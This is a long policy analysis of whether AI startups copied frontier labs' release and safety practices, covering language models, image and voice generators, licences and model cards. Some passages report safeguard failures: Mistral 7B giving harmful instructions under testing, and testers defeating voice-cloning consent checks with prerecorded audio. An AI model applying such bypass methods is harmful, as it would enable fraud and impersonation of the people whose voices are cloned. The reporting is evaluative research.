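In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI gave three reasons for publishing. First, some safety research requires a large model's weights, and the group thought it was safe to provide a model the size of GPT-3 because GPT-3 had existed for some time without catastrophe. Second, it estimated that the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99% of the damage by showing that the method worked. Companies with enough money could follow the recipe, and several already were. Third, it argued that withholding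 models would not make society less vulnerable to disinformation. It compared gated access to security theatre, because a company could charge for its API and claim credit for safety while giving up almost nothing.

The 99% figure is a judgement, and the argument behind it is more convincing for some users than for others. Free weights would help a small-time fraudster, who could not train a GPT-3, more than a state or large company that could. EleutherAI answered that a tiny share of dangerous actors cause nearly all the harm and would get the technology anyway. That may hold for organised propaganda, but it seems less likely for spam or petty fraud, where many unskilled people can each do some damage. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy also predicted that such models would become cheap and common whether or not EleutherAI released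 one.

EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Its permissive norm therefore applied only to models that resembled existing ones. Frontier labs moved towards a similar position several years later.

Other young developers chose OpenAI's business model. In June 2022 AI21 and Cohere, another startup that sold access to language models, joined OpenAI in publishing recommendations. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) says developers should publish usage rules and enforce them with measures such as rate limits, content filters, monitoring and a review of each application before it goes live. They should also evaluate their models, reduce harmful behaviour and document known weaknesses. The three companies hoped other developers, including those that published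 weights, would adopt the practices. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed statements of support.

The recommendations that AI21 and Cohere wrote with OpenAI show that two startups publicly endorsed much the same release practice as a frontier lab. They show less about who influenced whom, because the startups may have shaped the text as much as OpenAI did. All three companies drew on their experience of selling access through an API, where they faced similar problems with spam and abuse and had similar reasons to solve them. They also made money from restricted access. The recommendations would show that the norm had spread only if they changed the conduct of a developer that did not already sell access this way. They were voluntary and included no way to check whether even the three companies complied.

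### LLaMA and Mistral

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free in November 2022. A startup that rushed out a chatbot the following spring might have done so because it now considered fast public release acceptable, because it feared losing customers, or because new investors wanted a product. ChatGPT's launch changed all three conditions at once, so it is a poor test of whether startups adopt the norms of large labs.

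Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. The following month, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and users were soon sharing copies directly with one another as torrents. Startups could see from the leak how little protection an approval process gave once outsiders held the files, but they could not infer what Meta considered acceptable, because Meta had not chosen the leak.

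In June the US senator Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. The following month Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. This time anyone could apply to use the weights commercially, under a licence that forbade some uses. Meta had also trained the chat version to refuse dangerous requests. A startup could now cite Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, as a precedent for publishing a capable model.

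Two months later, Mistral AI, a Paris startup founded by former employees of DeepMind and Meta, released its first model, Mistral 7B. It posted a torrent link on Twitter with almost no explanation. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and lists no forbidden purposes. The safety researcher Paul Röttger asked the model 178 questions, and 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that the model explained how to kill a spouse and make crack cocaine. It refused some requests, but inconsistently.

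Mistral's stated reasons for releasing model weights mostly concerned rivals and customers. Its *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) said the company wanted to offer an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly" and to fight censorship and bias. It also said that customers with the weights could control costs, keep their data private and set their own guardrails, and that outsiders could audit the models for flaws. The company also planned to sell proprietary models, so the free ones could attract customers for a paid product.

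Mistral published its weights after Meta released Llama 2, so it could have been following Meta. The founders' backgrounds don't help much in deciding this, because some came from Meta, which had just published a model, and others from DeepMind, which had usually kept its language models closed. Mistral compared its model with Llama 2 but didn't cite Meta's decision as permission to publish. Competition better explains the company's statements. Its co-founder Arthur Mensch told an audience that many European customers would not want to rely on American providers, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). A company planning to serve those customers might well have published its weights even if Meta had kept Llama 2 private.

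Mistral followed only part of Meta's practice, however much Meta influenced it. It published the weights but left out the use restrictions and most of the safety training, which cost money or put off some customers. This fits the idea that permissive norms spread more easily than restrictive ones. But a company that cared only about price and performance would do the same, so this case alone cannot confirm the idea.

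Röttger's criticism is stronger evidence that a norm existed. He objected that Mistral had neither published a safety evaluation nor mentioned safety, although it was well funded and was presenting the model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been a key design principle. He was holding a startup to a standard that a much larger company had met. After he posted the model's answers, Mistral added a notice saying that the model had no moderation mechanism and that the company hoped to work with others on guardrails. The criticism apparently changed Mistral's documentation within days, but it didn't change the model.

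Mensch said a few days later that leaving out moderation "was not a mistake". He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write ordinary software or malware, and argued that whoever builds the application is responsible for safe distribution. He said model developers should supply tools for adding guardrails.

Mensch's argument has some merit. A crime novelist and a child doing homework need different limits, and a company that builds a product for either one knows its users better than Mistral does. People can also remove refusals from published weights by training the model further. But the argument assumes that users go through an application maker, and someone who downloads a torrent and runs the model at home does not. Mensch's division of labour also moves costs to smaller firms. The four-person company with the homework helper would have to buy or build the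 filters that Mistral left out, and it has far less money than Mistral, which raised €105 million four weeks after its launch.

### What made Mistral add safeguards?

Mistral later adopted practices that looked more like a large lab's. In *Child abuse prevention*, an undated page, the company says it has joined the child-safety group Thorn, the non-profit All Tech Is Human and "other leading companies" in a set of commitments. It promises to test models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material, assess models before hosting them, release products in phases and include a child-safety section in its model cards. Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

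The pledge is the best sign in Mistral's history that other developers' conduct affected its own. The company presents it as joining a collective effort, and the wording appears to come from a shared template, since the page still contains the placeholder "[insert Thorn resource here]". The placeholder also suggests that nobody read the page very carefully, which is a reason to look for evidence of the tests themselves before concluding that Mistral changed its practice. A common cause is also plausible, since child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries and investors and customers don't want to be associated with it. Mistral therefore had strong reasons to act whatever OpenAI or Anthropic did.

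In November 2024 Mistral AI released a tool that classifies text into nine categories of undesirable content. The company already used the same classifier to moderate its own chatbot, Le Chat, and customers were helping to develop the tool. *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) calls such safeguards critical for customers' products and mentions growing enthusiasm for them across industry and research.

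The moderation tool required no change of principle from Mistral. Mensch had said in October 2023 that model developers should provide guardrail tools. Once Mistral ran a chatbot, it was also an application maker, and by its own argument it was responsible for that application's safety. Customers' needs and a new line of business explain the tool at least as well as imitation of the labs does. The reference to enthusiasm across the industry leaves some room for the labs' influence, though it isn't about a specific lab or decision.

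### Withholding only the newest models

By 2025 some large developers had settled on a compromise much like EleutherAI's. That August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and two days later launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed product. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future ones private, citing new safety concerns. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an opinion piece, described an unspoken consensus that developers should publish weights only for models weaker than the best closed ones.

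The reason for the compromise is that people understand the risks of older capabilities better, so a developer is less likely to regret publishing an older model's weights. The commentary criticizes the compromise for making everyone else depend on a few companies for the best models because of risks that are still uncertain. It recommends instead that governments require outside evaluations before release. As the piece acknowledges, the compromise also suits the labs commercially, because they can give away an older model while charging for the newest.

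According to the commentary, open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 prompted the renewed American interest in open weights. Alibaba is a very large company, but DeepSeek was young and had far fewer staff than OpenAI. If DeepSeek's example contributed to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, then a small developer helped move a frontier lab towards a more permissive practice. The influence most likely came through competition, since a customer who can download a good Chinese model for free has less reason to pay for an American one.

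Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave smaller developers a much clearer example of caution. The decision is useful for the timing test because it was prompted by something specific to one lab, the hacking ability of its new model. It became harder to interpret after the government-requested limits on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because an American startup that then restricted a model could have been copying Anthropic, anticipating a similar request or responding to the same danger.

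A Chinese startup would be a better test. If it held back a model, a request from Washington would be a less likely explanation, though Beijing might have made its own request. Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and Z.AI, another open-weight developer, are obvious candidates. Z.AI co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which warns that weights cannot be recalled. That warning is an argument for waiting, but a developer can endorse it in print without holding back a model. Z.AI or Moonshot would have adopted the practice only if it had held back a model it otherwise would have published.

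A startup that trails the labs may never face that decision. Anthropic put a public version of Mythos on sale within three months, so a startup more than three months behind would reach the same hacking ability only after a lab was already selling it. The startup could then publish its weights and still keep to the compromise that OpenAI followed with gpt-oss, whether or not Anthropic's caution had influenced it.

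Publishing at that point would still differ from what Anthropic did, because Anthropic kept control of the version it sold. A startup that had adopted Anthropic's reasons would ask whether a model would be safe without that control, while one that had adopted only the compromise would check whether a stronger closed model was already available. If a startup withheld a model with dangerous hacking skills even though a lab was already selling a better one, that would suggest it had adopted the reasons.

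## Who followed whom in image and voice generation?

People can use image generators to fake a photograph of a neighbour and voice cloners to imitate a relative on the phone. Several large companies withheld such systems or limited who could use them, while startups offered similar ones to the public and then had to deal with the results. Journalists and consumer groups followed these products closely, so the order of events is fairly clear.

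### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI first released DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring of 2022. It then admitted about 1,000 people a week from a waitlist.

| Date in 2022 | Developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI | Previewed DALL-E 2 to selected users |
| May | Google | Announced a similar model, Imagen, without releasing it |
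| Mid-July | Midjourney, a startup | Opened its beta to everyone |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Began inviting a million people from the waitlist |
| Early to mid-August | Stability AI, a startup | Gave researchers access to Stable Diffusion |
| 22 August | Stability AI | Published Stable Diffusion's weights |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Ended the waitlist |
| 3 November | OpenAI | Let developers build on DALL-E through an API |

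Google was the strictest. Hany Farid, who studies faked media at the University of California, Berkeley, said in KQED's *The Cat Is Out of the Bag* that Google would not give him access even for forensic research, citing the risk of misuse.

OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the end of the waitlist to safety work. It says months of real use had helped the company strengthen its filters against sexual and violent images and find new ways to detect misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* mentions competition from a growing number of startups with more accessible generators, including Midjourney and Stability, but does not say it caused the decision.

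Stable Diffusion was probably not the main reason OpenAI expanded access, because OpenAI began inviting a million people on 20 July, a month before Stability published the weights. At its earlier rate of 1,000 people a week, it would have admitted only about 15,000 by then. Midjourney's beta is also an unlikely reason, since it had opened only days earlier and OpenAI had probably been preparing to charge a million users for longer than that. OpenAI could still have anticipated both releases.

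The dates do not show why OpenAI dropped the waitlist altogether in September. It may have finished its safety work that month, or it may have lowered its standard for finishing because customers could now go elsewhere. Both could be true, and OpenAI had good reason to mention only the first. Internal records from that summer would help, especially if they showed what the company still wanted to fix before opening access.

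Cost may also have been a reason for the waitlist. According to OpenAI's timeline, introducing pricing enabled it to admit more than a million users. Until then OpenAI had paid for every picture, so it might have used a waitlist even if nobody had misused the model. If so, the waitlist was partly a custom in Bicchieri's terms.

Even without taking any of OpenAI's customers, Stable Diffusion could also have weakened the company's case for waiting. Farid said his group got the model running on one of its own computers in about an hour, and that OpenAI's safeguards in some ways no longer mattered.

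If OpenAI followed its rivals, it did so mainly in deciding who could use DALL-E 2. The model still refused to draw a realistic picture of President Biden after the waitlist ended, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). Midjourney and Stable Diffusion blocked some content but could produce faces and pornography.

### What Stability AI borrowed

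Stability released Stable Diffusion in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but much faster. Just over a thousand researchers received the model first, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that more than 10,000 beta testers were also making 1.7 million images a day and that it was learning from what they made. The public release followed within about two weeks, whereas OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had taken nine months.

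Somebody leaked the weights during the two weeks they were supposed to stay private, and users of the forum 4chan made nude images with the model before its official release, ActuIA reported. Stability therefore already had evidence of misuse when it released the model.

The public version of Stable Diffusion came with a model card, a behavioural-use licence and a filter. The filter is on by default, but users can adjust it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains that the licence must accompany every copy of the model, and that any service built on the model must show the licence to its users. Many other developers later adopted similar licences.

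Farid's claim that Stable Diffusion had "zero guardrails" is too strong, because it had a licence and a filter. But he was close to right about people who set out to misuse it, because they had no reason to leave the filter on. Stability described the filter as removing images that the user might not want. OpenAI's filters also protected people who were not using the product, such as a politician in a fake photograph.

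The safeguards may not have come from OpenAI. Stability said it had developed them with the legal, ethics and technology teams at Hugging Face, the startup that had withheld its own language model in 2019 to align with OpenAI. In its launch announcement, Stability credited DALL-E 2 and Imagen as research that Stable Diffusion built on, but did not mention following OpenAI's or Google's release practices. The announcement also included a supportive statement from Biderman of EleutherAI. If Stability was trying to meet anyone's expectations, they were probably those of people who already favoured publishing weights.

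OpenAI may have influenced Stability more as a company to differ from than as one to follow. VentureBeat noted that on the day OpenAI ended its waitlist, Stability's new chief information officer published a post saying that the company was "putting the open back in AI". In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, written a week after the model's release, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) called the release of "the whole thing" the one crucial difference from models like DALL-E. A startup with less money than OpenAI could attract a lot of attention by being more open.

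Stability's later releases were somewhat more cautious. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022, Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data, which is harder for a user to undo than a filter on the generated images. OpenAI had already removed the most explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data. Users complained that Stability's filter had also discarded many harmless pictures of people, and the company relaxed it two weeks later in version 2.1. In February 2024, Stability opened a waitlist for Stable Diffusion 3, then published the weights of one version that June, free for non-commercial use only. These steps brought Stability closer to OpenAI's practice, but Stability needed revenue, so it also had a commercial reason to charge businesses for its models.

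### ElevenLabs and the companies that waited

A voice-cloning model can generate any speech in a person's voice from a short recording. In January 2023 Microsoft published a paper on VALL-E, which needed three seconds of speech, but did not release the model. Meta described a similar model, Voicebox, that June and withheld it, citing the risk of misuse.

OpenAI had built its own voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company first used the model only for voices it had chosen. It added speech to ChatGPT in September 2023 and two months later gave developers six preset voices made from recordings of professional actors. Late that year it let a small group of partners clone other people's voices. Its terms required them to get each speaker's explicit consent and to tell listeners that the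 voice was artificial. Startups in the group, such as the video company HeyGen, were therefore contractually bound to follow OpenAI's consent rule.

ElevenLabs, a startup whose founders had worked at Google and Palantir, opened its voice-cloning beta to the public on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. It could not have been defying OpenAI's example, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed Voice Engine. ElevenLabs could have known about VALL-E, but Microsoft had published its paper only 18 days earlier.

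Within a week, 4chan users were posting clips in celebrities' voices. Joseph Cox, who broke the story for Motherboard, described a clip of a voice like the actor Emma Watson's reading from *Mein Kampf*. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reported that the site's staff had cloned Joe Biden's voice in seconds and made it announce an invasion of Russia. ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse on 30 January. By 1 February, nine days after the launch, it had announced that free users could no longer clone voices and that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content and release a tool to detect its own audio.

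These restrictions did not prevent a more serious case a year later. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*. The detection tool at first gave a 2% chance that the recording was artificial or came from ElevenLabs, and gave 84% only after outside specialists had cleaned up the audio.

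ElevenLabs had about 40 employees at the time, five of whom worked on moderation. That was a considerable expense for a company of its size, but one it could afford. In the week of the calls, the company announced $80 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.1 billion, so the previous year's celebrity clips had evidently not deterred investors.

In February ElevenLabs introduced "no-go voices", a block on cloning the voices of candidates for president or prime minister, starting with those in the United States and Britain, and invited other AI companies to help improve it. On 29 March, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) recommended that any widely available voice-cloning service have a "no-go voice list" to protect prominent people.

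OpenAI may have taken the idea, or at least the name, from ElevenLabs, which would mean that a startup's safeguard influenced a frontier lab. But OpenAI had blocked DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures since July 2022, according to its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), so it did not need a startup to suggest the principle. Both companies were also preparing for a year of major elections, just after someone had used a clone of the president's voice to tell people not to vote.

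### Did other voice startups add safeguards?

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), researchers tried to make six popular tools, including ElevenLabs, produce false statements in politicians' voices. They got a convincing clone in 80% of 240 tests. ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but not those from continental Europe, according to OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024). The other five tools cloned every politician the researchers tried.

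ElevenLabs said it hoped its competitors would add similar features (Michigan Public, 2024). It had introduced its own block three months earlier, which gave small companies little time to build one, but some competitors had hardly started. Speechify had a policy against cloning people without their consent but no apparent way to enforce it, and PlayHT had no such policy.

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, tried to clone a private individual's voice with six voice-cloning products, using existing audio of one of its employees. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded in March 2025 that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

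| Product | What it required before cloning | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement that the user had the right to clone the voice | Anyone can tick a box |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | The researchers played existing audio from a computer |
| Descript | A recording of a set consent statement | A clone made with another service could read it |

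The table's details come from IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and NBC Miami. Descript had the best consent check of the six firms but was one of four that let people open an account with only a name and an email address, according to Thomas Claburn of The Register.

The test covered only one person's voice, and it measured how easily a user could clone that voice without permission, not how often criminals did so. It still fairly tested whether these companies enforced consent, since a criminal could do everything the researchers did. According to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me*, ElevenLabs pointed to other safeguards it already used, including its no-go list and a "voice CAPTCHA". A voice CAPTCHA compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a new script. This should have stopped the researchers, so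 ElevenLabs evidently did not apply it to the tool they used.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole test in 2026, but the Consumer Federation of America and law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one of the products, Speechify, again. In July the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reported that Speechify now asked users to read a script aloud, but accepted recordings of them saying something else and let them skip the step by uploading a file. The testers also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire message. The federation wanted regulators to investigate Speechify, so it had an interest in finding faults, but others can easily check these ones. If the account is accurate, Speechify had added a consent check that gave little protection, which is a clear case of decoupling.

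The no-go list did reach other startups when a US senator asked about it. In April 2026 Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed about scams, and her many questions included whether they detected attempts to create "no-go" voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. One startup had invited its rivals to adopt this safeguard, and now they might have to tell Congress that they lacked it. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reported that ElevenLabs answered reporters by listing its protections, while the other three did not immediately respond.

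### Imitation, competition or experience

The large companies' caution about access hardly spread to startups. Midjourney, Stability and ElevenLabs all opened to the public while bigger companies were holding back comparable systems. OpenAI's later advice also had little effect. In March 2024 it said that widely available voice-cloning services should verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, but a year later Consumer Reports found four products that relied on the user's word.

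A likely reason is that withholding their models would have hurt these startups far more than it hurt Hugging Face, which kept its chatbot running while it withheld its model in 2019. Microsoft could keep VALL-E unreleased and go on selling software. ElevenLabs sold artificial voices, so it would have had little to sell without a public product.

The labs may instead have followed startups, but this explanation fits images better than voices. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. But in late 2026, it still let only approved customers clone a voice from a recording, and the speaker had to record a set sentence giving consent. ElevenLabs had by then offered cloning to the public for almost four years. Waiting probably did OpenAI little harm because its main products did not depend on cloned voices, and ChatGPT could already talk using preset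 ones.

ElevenLabs' own troubles explain its safeguards better than any lab's example does. It restricted free accounts within days of the celebrity clips, and it blocked clones of presidential candidates' voices within weeks of the Biden calls. The gaps in its safeguards also fit this explanation. In 2024 its block covered American and British politicians but not French ones, and in 2025 it still let Consumer Reports clone the voice of an employee who was not a public figure. A company that had adopted a general norm of consent would have protected the employee too.

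Experience does not fully explain the differences in consent checks, because Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks without having been through anything as public as the Biden calls. Companies also learned little from one another's experience. The Biden calls were publicly reported, but two and a half years later Speechify's product could still reproduce them.

An incident also explains the timing of a company's safeguard better than the choice of safeguard. ElevenLabs might have thought of blocking imitations of politicians' voices by itself, or it might have remembered that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 already refused to draw politicians. The company's statements from the time do not credit OpenAI, and the idea was fairly obvious after robocalls imitating President Biden had reached thousands of voters.

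The clearest transfer from a lab came in June 2026, when ElevenLabs adopted SynthID, a Google DeepMind system that hides an inaudible watermark in generated audio (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). ElevenLabs says in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) that people can check for the mark with a free detector. The company could adopt SynthID without inventing its own watermark or turning away customers. But the watermark does not stop anyone from cloning a voice, and a person who answers a call from a supposed grandchild is unlikely to run the audio through a detector.

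## What do model repositories and product surveys show?

Most of the startups in these cases were well known. Thousands of other developers released models in the same years without press coverage, many of them on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. Each model there has a page, called a repository, that can show a licence and some documentation. Researchers can read these pages in bulk and count how often a practice appears. These counts cover far more developers than the case histories do, but a page seldom records why the developer chose the licence.

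### The rise of use restrictions

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted the licences on 174,163 Hugging Face repositories in January 2024. Behavioural-use licences known as RAIL (responsible AI licences) covered 24% of them, second only to Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that Mistral used. A year later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) looked at 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences covered 12.1% of the licensed models and open-source licences 61.5%.

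| Date | Repositories with a behavioural-use licence | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| January 2024, with Meta's Llama 2 licence | 45,266 | About 26% |
| 2025, with Llama and Google's Gemma | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

The number of models rose, which the 2025 paper describes as increasing adoption, but their share fell by about half, even though the later count used a broader definition. Most licensed models added after January 2024 had no use restrictions.

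The early growth of RAIL licences owed little to frontier labs. McDuff and colleagues attribute it to a few prominent projects and the models that people built from them. Two of the most important were BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, and Stable Diffusion, from a startup. OpenAI was keeping the weights of its main language models private, so it had no comparable licence for others to copy. Its API terms did forbid some uses, and the general idea of restricting use may have come partly from terms like those. Meta adopted use restrictions for Llama 2 in July 2023, when RAIL licences were already spreading. Six months later, Meta's licence covered 3,566 repositories, less than a tenth of the RAIL total.

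McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four people who had released prominent models or software under behavioural-use licences. The interviewees wanted to publish their work but worried about what others would do with it. One, a researcher and entrepreneur, said that adapting a licence was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team lacked. This makes a ready-made licence attractive to a small team. In the published quotations, no interviewee mentions following a lab's example, but none of the nine interview questions was about that. The four had worked in AI for an average of 18 years, so they may not be typical of people who start companies.

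Some developers have changed their position on use restrictions. DeepSeek put them on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stability dropped the restrictions on Stable Diffusion and later restored them. McDuff and colleagues think developers are unsure about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. Whatever its reason, DeepSeek, a young company, moved away from use restrictions while Meta and Google still had them on Llama and Gemma.

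### How a model inherits its licence

Suppose someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw dogs and publishes the result. The original licence requires them to attach the same use restrictions to the new model. If 999 people do this, Hugging Face gains 999 repositories with a behavioural-use licence, although only Stability decided that such a licence was a good idea. The 999 were following a contract that some of them may never have read, and a fine-tuning tool could have filled in the licence field for them.

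The count for January 2024 probably contains many cases like this. All seven licences that McDuff and colleagues analysed require later developers to pass on the restrictions, and image generators were the most common type of model to carry them. Inheritance could also explain why the share later fell. Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen came with open-source licences that forbid no uses, so a developer who fine-tuned one of them had no restrictions to pass on. The share can therefore rise or fall with the popularity of a few base models even if developers' opinions about misuse stay the same.

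Many developers also drop restrictions that they are supposed to keep. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, found that licences tend to become more permissive as one model is built from another. Gemma's and Llama's licences are among those most often replaced by looser ones, even though Gemma's terms require anyone who shares a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked models into software projects and found that in 35.5% of these transitions, the project's own permissive licence removed restrictive clauses.

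A developer who believed that responsible people restrict the use of their models would presumably keep existing restrictions, though some who dropped them may have been careless. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains of datasets, models and applications, and found that in 91,067 of them, material with an unknown licence was later given a definite one. Owners rarely pursue such breaches, so developers face few consequences whether they drop restrictions out of carelessness or defiance.

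People who write their own licence give better evidence of conviction. McDuff and colleagues put a free licence generator online in March 2024, with ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. By May 2025 people had used it to make 308 licences, excluding obvious tests, and had customised the clauses in about half of them. These users had sought out restrictions and chosen among them. But about 250 repositories had behavioural-use terms for every licence the generator produced, and an unknown number of other people will have chosen a standard licence just as deliberately.

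By January 2026, use restrictions were more common among popular models than across the whole site. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models and found that about 21%, including Gemma, had use policies, while 61.4% had permissive licences. The reverse was true in 2024, when RAIL licences ranked lower by downloads than by number of models. Llama and Gemma probably account for some of the change. If so, large companies kept up the practice among the most downloaded models, while most smaller developers released theirs without use restrictions.

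### Full and empty model cards

Model cards have a clearer origin in a large company than behavioural-use licences do. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2019. They wanted developers to report a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, and the ethical problems it might cause. Hugging Face then built the term into its site, where it applies the label "Model Card" to whatever introductory text a developer uploads, without checking the contents.

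In October 2022, 42.8% of the models on the site had a card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used keywords to identify which sections the 32,111 cards contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
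| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A developer who has just trained a model already knows how it was trained, but documenting its evaluation and limitations takes further work and may also put off users. Software wrote 542 of the 639 environmental sections automatically because of a default setting, so most of those sections don't show that developers were worried about carbon.

Writing a model card takes little time and might attract users. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, and each took about 40 minutes. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in the second of two batches, while downloads of similar models without new cards did not change significantly. The first batch showed no benefit, possibly because the following weeks included Thanksgiving. Most developers still left out their model's limitations,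 and many would surely have spent the 40 minutes if they had expected other developers to disapprove. However, the employee had a background in AI research, and a developer who has never tested a model would need much longer to write an honest evaluation section.

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues tested whether labelling a document a model card made a difference to its contents. They checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions. The documents came from four sources: popular models on Hugging Face, companies' model cards, projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had chosen to write model cards, and GitHub projects that never mentioned them. Hugging Face's cards contained about as much information as the GitHub documents that weren't presented as model cards. Companies' cards did best on 11 questions, and the voluntary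 GitHub cards did best on eight. The GitHub developers who chose to write model cards wrote fuller ones than the Hugging Face developers, whose documents got the label from the site.

The companies' cards often lacked detail as well. One addressed ethics by stating that the company had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but did not mention other sources of bias. Across all four groups, fewer than 10% of the documents described how the developer had measured or reduced an ethical problem. A startup that copied a typical company's card would therefore also have left some sections nearly empty.

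Later studies are mixed on whether cards have improved. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that more than 90% covered the model's design, computing needs and performance. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially. These figures are far higher than those for 2022, but 100 selected cards are weak evidence about the whole site. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used automatically generated inventories of models on the site and found technical limitations in 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%. The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022, when 17.4% of cards had a limitations section.

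The results are easier to reconcile if popular models are the ones with full cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) checked 18 popular cards and found a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, 99.6% had a card and about three-quarters had fields specifically about safety. But most models on the site still seem to have little documentation of what could go wrong.

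Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models on how much their developers disclosed. The largest developers scored about 80%, and smaller ones between 40% and 65%. Some of that gap arises because the scoring gives a lot of weight to risks that frontier labs worry about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception by the model. The thirty-person company with the Portuguese legal model would lose points for disclosing nothing about biological weapons, even though its customers need to know how often the model misreads a lease.

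Decoupling would require a card that describes a policy or test that the developer does not carry out, and none of these studies checked for that. An empty card is not necessarily an example, since a student who uploads a model with two lines of text hasn't promised to test anything. The studies also do not separate startups from students, universities and large companies, so a low average for the site may reflect hobbyists more than firms with customers.

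### What the agent surveys found

Surveys of commercial products give a closer view of the startups that build on other companies' models. Two cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or editing files with limited supervision. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 agents available at the end of 2024. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 prominent agents a year later, in more detail.

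| Public information | 67 agents, end of 2024 | 30 agents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19.4%) | 15 (50%) |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

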